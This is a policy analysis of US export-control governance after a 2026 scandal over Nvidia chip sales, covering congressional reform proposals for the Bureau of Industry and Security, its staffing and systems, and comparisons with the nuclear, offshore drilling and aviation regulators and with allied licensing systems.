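Congress had been asking about delays at BIS before the scandal. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to BIS, dated 27 July 2026, about the bureau's staff losses and its slower enforcement and rule-writing. After Bessent's interview, Congress began asking about Lutnick himself. "Why did he choose to sell advanced chips?" asked Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. Reuters reported that senior White House officials were considering whether to remove Lutnick.

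Lutnick agreed in mid-November to appear before the Banking Committee on 10 December, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* (2026), and then backed out. On 1 December the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called this "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was ready to compel him to testify. Scott also ordered Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer to preserve documents, according to *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026). Three people familiar with the talks said the White House had first told Lutnick not to attend, according to EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia’s China-Related Chips* (2026).

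Lutnick changed his position twice more in two days. On 2 December he offered to testify in private, according to Political Wire's *Lutnick Will Testify to Senators in Private Hearing* (2026). On 3 December the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify voluntarily at a public hearing on 17 December and had committed to answering the committee's questions. CBS published its report on stalled investigations the same day, and Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, responded to it by suggesting that the House Judiciary Committee look into the department in January.

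The criminal cases continue separately. Nvidia has received subpoenas in investigations of possible chip smuggling to China, but the government is treating it as a witness rather than the focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

Senators could learn a good deal from finding out when a department first proposed listing Megaspeed, when the chair circulated the proposal, when the committee voted, and when a draft reached Kessler or Lutnick. A long wait before the vote would mean that the other departments had not used their power, while a long wait after it would support Bessent. These dates should be in the files of Commerce and the other departments on the committee. The three companies that Scott told to preserve documents are unlikely to have them.

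## Reforms that would leave the bureau in Commerce

During 2026 members of Congress proposed several ways to limit Commerce's control of export decisions while leaving the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the department. The delay in listing Megaspeed increased interest in such measures, but most had been introduced by June. They would cost less than moving the bureau to the Defense Department, because it would keep its staff, files and offices. But each would change only one or two steps of the process, and Commerce would still run the rest.

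| Proposal | Main change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Baird amendment | Other departments could make Commerce start work on a rule | Offered for the House defence bill in June; unclear whether the House adopted it |
| Blackburn and Kelly bill (S. 4840) | A legal deadline for votes on the Entity List | Introduced in June |
| McCormick amendment | Majority votes on disputed licences for China and some other countries | Offered for the House defence bill in June; unclear whether the House adopted it |
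| Project 2025 | Equal votes on all disputed licences | Not in the current rules |
| Cramer and Kim bill | New technical advisers and changes to licensing | Introduced in June |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress could review and block licences for AI chips | Congressional leaders have agreed to put it in the final defence bill |

### Letting other departments start a rule

Only Commerce can currently write new export control rules, according to *Congressman Baird’s Legislation to Increase Interagency Collaboration on Export Decisions*, from the office of Representative Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican. His proposed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy each submit a new rule, or a change to an existing one, to the Export Administration Review Board, the cabinet-level body that now hears licence disputes.

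Suppose the Secretary of State wants BIS to complete its controls on exports that help foreign armed forces and intelligence services. BIS proposed such a rule in July 2024, and the amendment lists a final version among the changes State could request. The request would go through four steps:

1. State submits the proposal to the Board, on which Commerce, State, Defense and Energy each have a vote.
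2. The Board votes within 30 days. A member who needs more information can add another 30 days, but only if State agrees.
3. If at least three departments vote in favour, the Secretary of Commerce must begin the rulemaking. A tie defeats the proposal.
4. BIS drafts the rule and Commerce issues it. The amendment sets no deadline for this step.

The law requires Commerce only to consult the other departments. They can comment on a draft, but if Commerce does not want to write one, they have to persuade the White House to intervene. Baird's amendment would give them a formal vote. It would also replace "consultation" with "coordination" in the law, but it does not define the new word.

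A proposal that Commerce opposed would pass only if State, Defense and Energy all supported it. Treasury could not submit proposals or vote, although it helped write the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. The departments could also use the power to loosen controls. The amendment requires State to review which countries have aligned their controls closely enough with US controls to qualify for a licence exception, and State could then ask the Board to change the exception.

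Baird's office says the plan would require three of the four departments to agree before a control takes final effect. The June text is weaker, because the Board votes only on whether to start work on a control. Commerce could still write a rule that did less than the other departments wanted, and it could loosen or repeal other rules without a vote. Its withdrawal of the 2024 firearms rule, for example, would not have needed the Board's approval. The other departments could have asked the Board to restore that rule, but Commerce would have drafted the replacement.

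The power would lapse three years after the amendment became law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed a stand-alone version of Baird's plan and that the full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October. FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026) lists five measures that a coalition of more than 20 security experts and advocates wanted in the defence bill, and Baird's plan is not among them. FDD Action, the advocacy group that led the coalition, gave priority to restricting chips, chipmaking equipment and access to AI.

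### A deadline for Entity List votes

Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn and Democratic Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act, S. 4840, on 18 June 2026. It would require the End-User Review Committee to vote on any proposed change to the Entity List within 30 days, unless its members unanimously agreed to suspend the vote, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation’s Entity List* (2026). Representative Ann Wagner had introduced a House version in March.

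The current regulations set a 30-day limit, but it starts only when the Commerce chair circulates a proposal. The bill would cover the time before circulation only if its 30 days began when a department submitted the proposal. Putting the deadline in law would at least stop Commerce from removing it by changing its own regulations.

A faster vote would not have sped up the listings of more than 100 Chinese companies that the committee had reportedly approved but Commerce had not published. For such cases, Congress would need to set a deadline for publishing a listing after the vote. Ripon Advance's account of S. 4840 mentions no such deadline. Congress could exempt cases in which the Justice Department certifies that a listing would harm a criminal investigation.

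Baird's amendment might offer another way to revive a stalled listing, because BIS adds companies to the list by changing its regulations. State, Defense and Energy could vote to make Commerce start such a change, though Commerce would still control the final step.

### Votes on disputed licences

In his chapter for Project 2025, Gilman proposed ending BIS's power to overrule the other departments on disputed licences and giving each department an equal vote. If they still disagreed, the decision would go to the President's national security adviser and the Secretaries of Defense, State, Commerce and Energy. If those five voted, the adviser could break a tie between the Secretaries, which would often give the White House the deciding vote.

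Gilman also wanted the Under Secretary who heads BIS, rather than an assistant secretary, to lead the resolution of disputes. He thought the Under Secretary would be better able to consider different views. That would depend on who held the post. Jeffrey Kessler, the current Under Secretary, has reportedly told staff to approve H200 sales despite other departments' objections.

Representative Rich McCormick of Georgia proposed a narrower change in June 2026, in another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) already says the Operating Committee "may" decide certain matters by majority vote. McCormick's amendment would change "may" to "shall" and extend the rule to exports to Russia and to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China. The chair would decide only if the committee could not reach a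 majority.

A binding vote would have changed at most 60 of the chair's 412 disputed decisions in the fiscal years 2017 to 2019, or 15 per cent. The maximum would have been lower under McCormick's amendment, since some of the 60 probably concerned countries it does not cover. A binding vote could also affect other cases, because a chair who expects to lose has more reason to compromise. The majority would also no longer have to appeal within five days.

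### Licensing letters and technical advisers

Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, also introduced the Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act in June. It would create technical advisory committees to review controls on chips, AI, robotics, aerospace systems and weapons of mass destruction, according to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026). Members would have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and new members would replace them every three years. The bill would also give Commerce 120 days to report to Congress on a 2025 rule against AI chip smuggling.

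Regular turnover among advisers would make it harder for one company's expert to influence the same controls for a decade. New members would probably still come largely from the industries they advised on, because those industries employ many of the engineers who understand the technology. Non-disclosure agreements protect secrets but do not remove an adviser's interest in their company's sales.

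Michael McCaul, whose committee reviewed BIS in 2023, leads the House bill called the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act*. It deals with "is-informed" letters, in which BIS tells a particular company that it needs a licence for exports that the general rules may not cover. These letters let BIS act quickly without publishing a rule. The bill would require the resulting licences to go through the same review by other departments as any other licence. It would also clarify what it means for officials to presume that they should refuse a licence, according to FDD Action (2026).

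McCaul, who had earlier considered moving export control to another agency, also offered the bill as an amendment to the defence bill.

### Congressional review of chip licences

The AI OVERWATCH Act would borrow a procedure that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Before approving a licence for advanced AI chips, Commerce would send it to Congress for a 30-day review, according to FDD Action (2026). Congress could block the licence by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. The House version applies to exports to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*).

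Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the 2022 relocation bill as a representative, introduced the Senate version on 30 April 2026 with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. According to FDD Action (2026), the Senate bill would also require Commerce to make certifications to Congress before approving these exports, ban sales of the most capable chips to adversaries, and speed up exports to allies by trusted American companies.

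The President can veto a joint resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The review would therefore give Congress less power than the veto described in Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. Congress would probably have needed a two-thirds majority to block the H200 sales that President Trump approved in December 2025. Members would have more power over a licence that the President did not care about. The review would also force Commerce to disclose sales before they happened, when publicity could still change the decision.

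Republican support has grown since the Nvidia scandal. Talking Points Memo reported in late November that a bill to tighten chip controls might attract enough votes to override a veto. But winning two-thirds majorities in Congress once, during a scandal, would probably be easier than winning them for each later licence.

The version that leaders agreed to add to the defence bill therefore relies partly on a fixed ban. For at least 18 months, it would prohibit sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The ban would bind the President and whichever department issued licences, but Commerce would still make the first decision on licences subject to congressional review.

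On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, gave the plan the last approval it needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's report that he had not previously signalled support. By 4 December, neither chamber had voted on the final package. Opponents include Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, who urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) to pass a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

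### Whether the bureau needs more staff

Another explanation for the bureau's failures is that it has too few people and poor computer systems. If so, changing who votes would do little good, and moving the bureau to another department would not by itself add staff. GAO's June 2025 review of BIS considerably supports this view.

BIS processed 24,782 licence applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023. The part of the bureau that handles them had almost the same number of positions at the beginning and end of the period GAO studied, so applications per position rose from about 114 to about 174. Additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465 a year. The bureau as a whole gained 182 positions between 2013 and 2024, but 104 of them went to a new office outside export control, which protects American communications and information technology from foreign adversaries.

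GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. Its last plan, from 2016, was meant to guide budgets until 2022, but BIS stopped mentioning it in budget requests after 2017. BIS officials could not say what had happened to it, because the employees who worked on it had left. In March 2024 BIS asked for more experts in a new assessment, but it did not give GAO the model behind its figures. Without a long-term plan, Congress cannot easily judge whether a request for more staff is too large or too small.

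Poor computer systems make it harder for the other departments to challenge BIS. The bureau processes applications on an unclassified system and sends them to the reviewers through a classified one run by Defense. Its reports on the risks of foreign buyers are on a third system, which only a few people in the other departments can open. Energy officials told GAO that they sometimes did not know such a report existed. An equal vote would be less useful to Energy if its reviewer had not seen BIS's warning about the buyer.

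GAO recommended that BIS write a long-term workforce plan, give reviewers all relevant information, consult them before changing conditions on a licence and agree on written guidance for those conditions. Commerce accepted all four recommendations and could carry them out without a new law, although better computer systems would cost money. Part of the remedy depends on Defense, which BIS told GAO would be responsible for adding features to the classified system.

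The White House has been inconsistent about that money. In March 2025 its Office of Management and Budget withheld $20 million in emergency funding that Congress had set aside for BIS. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Patty Murray, its senior Democrat, challenged the administration's authority to accept only part of the emergency money Congress had approved, Washington Trade & Tariff Letter reported. A president could do the same to a bureau in the Defense Department or to an independent agency.

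For fiscal 2026, the same administration asked Congress for the largest budget increase in the bureau's history, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request*.

| | Enacted for 2024 | Requested for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $191 million | $303 million |
| All positions | 585 | 830 |
| Licensing and rule-writing positions | 218 | 237 |
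| Enforcement positions | 247 | 473 |

Most of the requested positions were for investigators at home and export control officers abroad. BIS reported that its agents already had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each. The licensing side would have grown by only 9 per cent, far less than its workload had grown since 2013. These were the administration's requests, and Congress did not have to fund them. Even with funding, the bureau might not be able to fill its posts or keep experienced people, as its recent loss of nearly a fifth of its staff shows.

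A staff shortage should slow both approvals and restrictions, while a bias towards exports should mainly slow restrictions. The 2025 backlog fits a staff shortage, since exporters waited months for licences. In 2026, BIS reportedly hurried to approve H200s while its leaders resisted acting against suspected diverters, which fits a bias towards exports better. Hiring more staff would probably have helped with the backlog, but it seems less likely to have changed the later decisions, which officials attributed to Kessler and Secretary Lutnick.

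### What Commerce would still control

Some of these reforms would slow decisions. Licence applications for China took about 77 days on average in 2022, so a 30-day review by Congress would lengthen a typical case by about 40 per cent. According to Tom's Hardware, the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would go further by ending existing licences and refusing new ones until the administration submitted a national security strategy. Supporters may accept this for the few chips covered, since they want fewer such sales. Delay is harder to justify if the new procedures also slow harmless exports, or an urgent restriction that BIS could have imposed by letter.

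Baird's 30-day vote is less likely to cause delay, because it would mostly matter for rules that Commerce did not want to start. Majority voting on the Operating Committee could even save time by avoiding appeals. But more votes mean more work for State, Energy and BIS. When State waived its reviews of some firearms exports, it lost the chance to object to risky sales, and a stronger vote would not prevent it from waiving reviews.

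Shared decisions can also make it harder to tell who is responsible. If the Board ordered a rule over Commerce's objection and the rule failed, Commerce could blame the departments that had demanded it, and they could blame Commerce's drafting. The present system has a similar problem, as the argument over Megaspeed showed. Giving Congress the date and result of each vote would help it distinguish a department that opposed a restriction from one that approved it and then delayed. Baird's amendment does a little of this by requiring State to report some of the changes the Board approves.

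Commerce would also keep most of its control over how the rules work in practice. BIS would draft the definitions and exceptions that determine which products a rule covers, answer companies' questions about them, and decide how many people to assign to the work. A majority vote for a licence condition would not protect the condition if BIS could still delete it afterwards, as GAO found BIS had done.

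The Secretary of Commerce would also keep authority over BIS's investigators. The Chip Security Act, one of the three measures due to go into the defence bill, would require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips shipped abroad, according to Faisal. That could give investigators better evidence of diversion. But if former officials are right that Lutnick impeded chip-smuggling cases, which his spokesperson denies, a Secretary could still stop BIS from pursuing that evidence.

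## Regulators separated from promotion, and export control in other countries

People who want to move the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assume that another department or agency would make better decisions. The satellite transfers are a poor test of this because the law changed along with the department. More evidence comes from three American agencies that once promoted the industries they regulated, and from allies that have placed export control in different ministries. The American reforms all followed accidents or public controversy, which would probably have made the regulators stricter for a while even without a reorganisation.

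### Nuclear power after 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors much larger than any in operation. Engineers feared that if one of these lost its cooling water, the core could melt through the containment building. The emergency cooling systems meant to prevent this had been tested very little.

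The AEC planned a test reactor to study such accidents. But according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator, the AEC diverted money from that project and other safety research to fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume. The AEC's regulatory staff and safety advisers complained. Then, in small experiments in 1970 and 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the break that had drained the model reactor, without reaching the core.

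The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. Even so, the AEC tried to keep it from the public and withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. News of the tests could have slowed licensing and weakened support for the breeder programme. Export control has few examples that show the harm of a dual mandate this plainly. The same AEC leaders decided how much to spend on safety and on a new technology, and they concealed results that threatened the technology.

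The AEC's regulatory staff did impose requirements over the industry's protests. They were also overworked, as their number grew by about 50 per cent between 1965 and 1970 while their caseload grew by about 600 per cent. In October 1971 a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its battles and described the agency as a referee. The AEC's leaders were therefore changing their approach three years before Congress restructured the agency.

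Congress found in *Public Law 93-438* (1974) that separating regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission's other work was in the public interest. Development went to a new energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, and regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Critics had compared the Atomic Energy Commission to a fox guarding a henhouse, but President Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency during the energy crisis, apparently hoping to license plants faster. The idea of an independent export licensing agency later attracted both critics of the conflict of interest and people who wanted faster licensing.

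The split gave the regulators the final decision on safety, so officials in charge of development could no longer overrule them. But after about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, investigators appointed by President Carter saw evidence that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. They also blamed poor operator training and a failure to act on warnings from earlier incidents, both of which can happen without a conflict of interest.

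After the accident, the NRC tightened its training requirements, stationed at least two inspectors at each plant site and issued no full-power operating licence until August 1980. These changes came more than four years after the NRC opened, so the accident probably did more to prompt them than separating regulation from promotion had.

Congress removed promotion from the nuclear regulator's role in 1974, but the NRC must still respond to presidents who want more reactors. In September 2026 it proposed a broad overhaul of its rules under an executive order to refocus on encouraging nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. The order restored some of the promotional role that Congress had removed. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, had defended the agency's autonomy in June while calling for faster licensing, Acharya (2026) reported in *‘Independence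 does not mean isolation’*.

### Offshore drilling, separated and recombined

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, regulated the safety of their drilling and collected the government's revenue. More drilling meant more revenue, and stricter safety rules could delay drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill.

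Reviews by the Interior Department and an independent commission called for separating safety enforcement from leasing, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. Interior moved revenue collection to a separate office in 2010. The next year it gave leasing and environmental review to one new bureau and safety enforcement to another. All three stayed under the Secretary of the Interior, so the reform was more like the 1987 separation of export control from promotion within Commerce than like moving a function to another department.

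Interior reversed part of the reform on 10 July 2026 with an order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, that reunited leasing and safety in one bureau. The department argued that operational failures by companies had mainly caused the 2010 disaster, and that having two bureaus duplicated executives, computer systems and support staff. It promised to keep the safety rules adopted since the spill, and it left revenue collection in a separate office to avoid conflicts of interest.

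Juliette Kayyem, an official in the federal response to the spill, told E&E News that when the two tasks are combined, "the push to focus on the licensing starts to overwhelm". Environmental groups made a similar complaint to the Associated Press (2026) about the old agency's closeness to industry. Democratic lawmakers asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Former investigators of offshore regulation warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

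Neither side has shown whether separation made drilling safer. After the spill, Interior also strengthened its rules on well control and blowout preventers and expanded its inspection capacity, so any fall in accidents could be due to those changes. Disasters on the scale of Deepwater Horizon are so rare that 15 years without another is weak evidence. The July order reports more than 12,000 inspections a year but does not compare accident rates before and after the split.

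Congress divided the AEC by law, and that division has lasted more than 50 years. The Secretary of the Interior divided the department's offshore agency by order, so a later Secretary could undo the division the same way.

### Aviation safety after 1996

Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the tasks of promoting aviation and regulating its safety in 1958. In May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics argued that the FAA's duty to promote the industry might be compromising safety. That October, Congress removed language about promotion from the FAA's mandate, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*

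The *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* made this change by rewording the law, and the FAA remained one agency. The aviation policy in the U.S. Code's *§40101. Policy* (2011) makes safety the highest priority but still includes encouraging and developing civil aeronautics. The closest equivalent for export control would be to rewrite the Export Control Reform Act's statement of policy and leave BIS in Commerce.

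American airline travel became much safer over the next two decades. But better aircraft, warning systems and training had been making it safer since long before then, so the new wording can't explain much of the improvement.

Critics again accused the FAA of being too close to industry after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees, a practice Congress had encouraged. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the government's did, and removing the agency's duty to promote aviation could not change that. Export licensing officers similarly depend on companies' engineers.

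### Research on competing goals

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), law professor Eric Biber draws on economics and political science to argue that agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. Officials receive fewer rewards for success that nobody can see. The problem is especially difficult for agencies that manage public land, according to Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008). These agencies can measure the timber they sell more easily than the forest damage they prevent.

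Export licensing fits this theory well. BIS can count its licence applications and the days it takes to decide them, but nobody can measure how many weapons its refusals kept rivals from building. If Congress and the White House judge the bureau by its backlog, its officials have a reason to value speed over caution. Moving BIS to the Defense Department would not make the security benefit easier to measure, though Defense might care more about it.

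Christopher Carrigan, who studies public policy at George Washington University, compared a broad set of federal agencies in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) and found that those balancing more programmes performed worse. This supports the common view that extra duties harm an agency. But counting programmes does not measure the conflict between them. An agency with two clashing programmes may have a more serious conflict of interest than one with eight compatible programmes.

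Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail?* is more sceptical of separation and challenges the idea that conflicting missions explain regulatory failures. It grew out of a 2012 doctoral dissertation on how policymakers overhauled regulators after the financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and the nuclear meltdown at Fukushima in Japan. Carrigan combined statistical analysis with a detailed study of American offshore regulation. He also examines the Federal Reserve and Japan's nuclear safety agency, according to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

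Carrigan attributes much of the problem in the offshore case to political pressure for oil production, which would also have reached a regulator with no leasing duties. Combining tasks can also help, because the people who lease a tract and those who oversee drilling on it need much of the same information. If they work in separate agencies, each may miss something the other knows. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), he urged policymakers to resist reorganising an agency after a disaster.

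His two findings are compatible. Agencies with more duties may do worse on average, but splitting one may still make it worse if its tasks depend on each other. Learning only from disasters is also a problem, because investigators look for conflicting duties after a regulator fails but rarely examine agencies that combine the same duties without incident.

The argument about shared information is weak for BIS and the International Trade Administration (ITA). A licensing officer learns little from a colleague who recruits buyers for a trade show, and the firearms cases showed the risk of having that colleague also check the buyers. The argument is much stronger within BIS, where rule-writers, licensing officers and investigators need to learn from one another. A transfer would therefore lose less if it kept those three groups together.

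Carrigan's emphasis on political pressure is harder for supporters of a move to answer, since President Trump himself approved the H200 sales to China.

### Where four allies put export control

Japan has separated regulation from promotion in nuclear power but not in export control. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. In 2012 the government replaced the agency with a new regulator attached to the Environment Ministry. METI kept export control, although it also supports Japanese chipmakers and oversees the country's trade promotion body.

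Germany and the United Kingdom also place dual-use licensing under an economy or trade ministry. The Netherlands places it under the Foreign Ministry, but that ministry is also responsible for foreign trade.

| Country | Who runs dual-use licensing | How security and foreign ministries take part | Does the responsible ministry also promote exports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | METI | METI can consult the Foreign Ministry; the National Security Council considers important arms transfers | Yes |
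| Germany | An export control office under the Economy Ministry | The Foreign Office advises on sensitive cases; a cabinet committee under the Chancellor decides major arms exports | Yes |
| United Kingdom | A joint unit based in the Department for Business and Trade | Foreign Office and Ministry of Defence staff assess applications within the unit | Yes |
| Netherlands | The Foreign Ministry sets policy; a customs office issues licences | The Foreign Ministry decides sensitive cases, with advice from other parts of government | Yes |

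All four allies therefore have a version of Commerce's dual mandate, and most have a weaker check on it than Defense's formal right to escalate a disputed American licence. Critics of Commerce cannot cite these allies as models of separation, but defenders cannot assume the arrangement is good because it is common. Governments may have given the work to trade ministries simply because they already dealt with exporters.

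Germany briefly went further in separating export control from promotion. After German companies helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant in the 1980s, the government created a dedicated export control office in 1992. The office stayed under the Economy Ministry, and in 2001 the government merged it with one that administered support for business. In Japan, it emerged in 1987 that Toshiba Machine had used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Japan raised its penalties and strengthened enforcement but did not separate the two roles, leaving licensing with METI's predecessor.

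Britain's experience shows that involving security ministries does not guarantee strict decisions. In the late 1980s junior ministers responsible for trade, foreign affairs and defence agreed to relax the guidelines on exports to Iraq and did not tell Parliament. For about four decades, until 2008, the Ministry of Defence also housed the government's arms sales organisation.

Australia has a single licensing office in its Defence Department, which is closer to what Representative Banks proposed for the United States in 2022. But in 2018 the Australian government also set up an office in that department to promote defence exports. Moving export control to a defence ministry can therefore create a new dual mandate, although one centred on weapons rather than civilian chips.

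Japan and the Netherlands both make chipmaking equipment that China needs, and they restricted exports of it within about six weeks of each other. Japan restricted 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted some advanced machines made by the Dutch company ASML that September. These similar policies are weak evidence of what METI or the Dutch Foreign Ministry would have chosen alone, because both governments had negotiated with Washington, which had been pressing them to join its controls of October 2022.

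The United States could also apply legal pressure, because its rules can cover foreign machines that contain American parts or technology. In 2023 it used these rules to restrict two older ASML models, and a year later the Dutch government took over their licensing. A strict Dutch rule may therefore reflect a wish to regain control over a Dutch company's exports as much as the Foreign Ministry's view of China.

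It would be more useful to compare how often each trade ministry approved sales over objections from foreign or defence ministry officials, counting only sales that Washington had not asked its allies to block. Even then, differences in the countries' laws and industries would make it hard to isolate the effect of which ministry is in charge.
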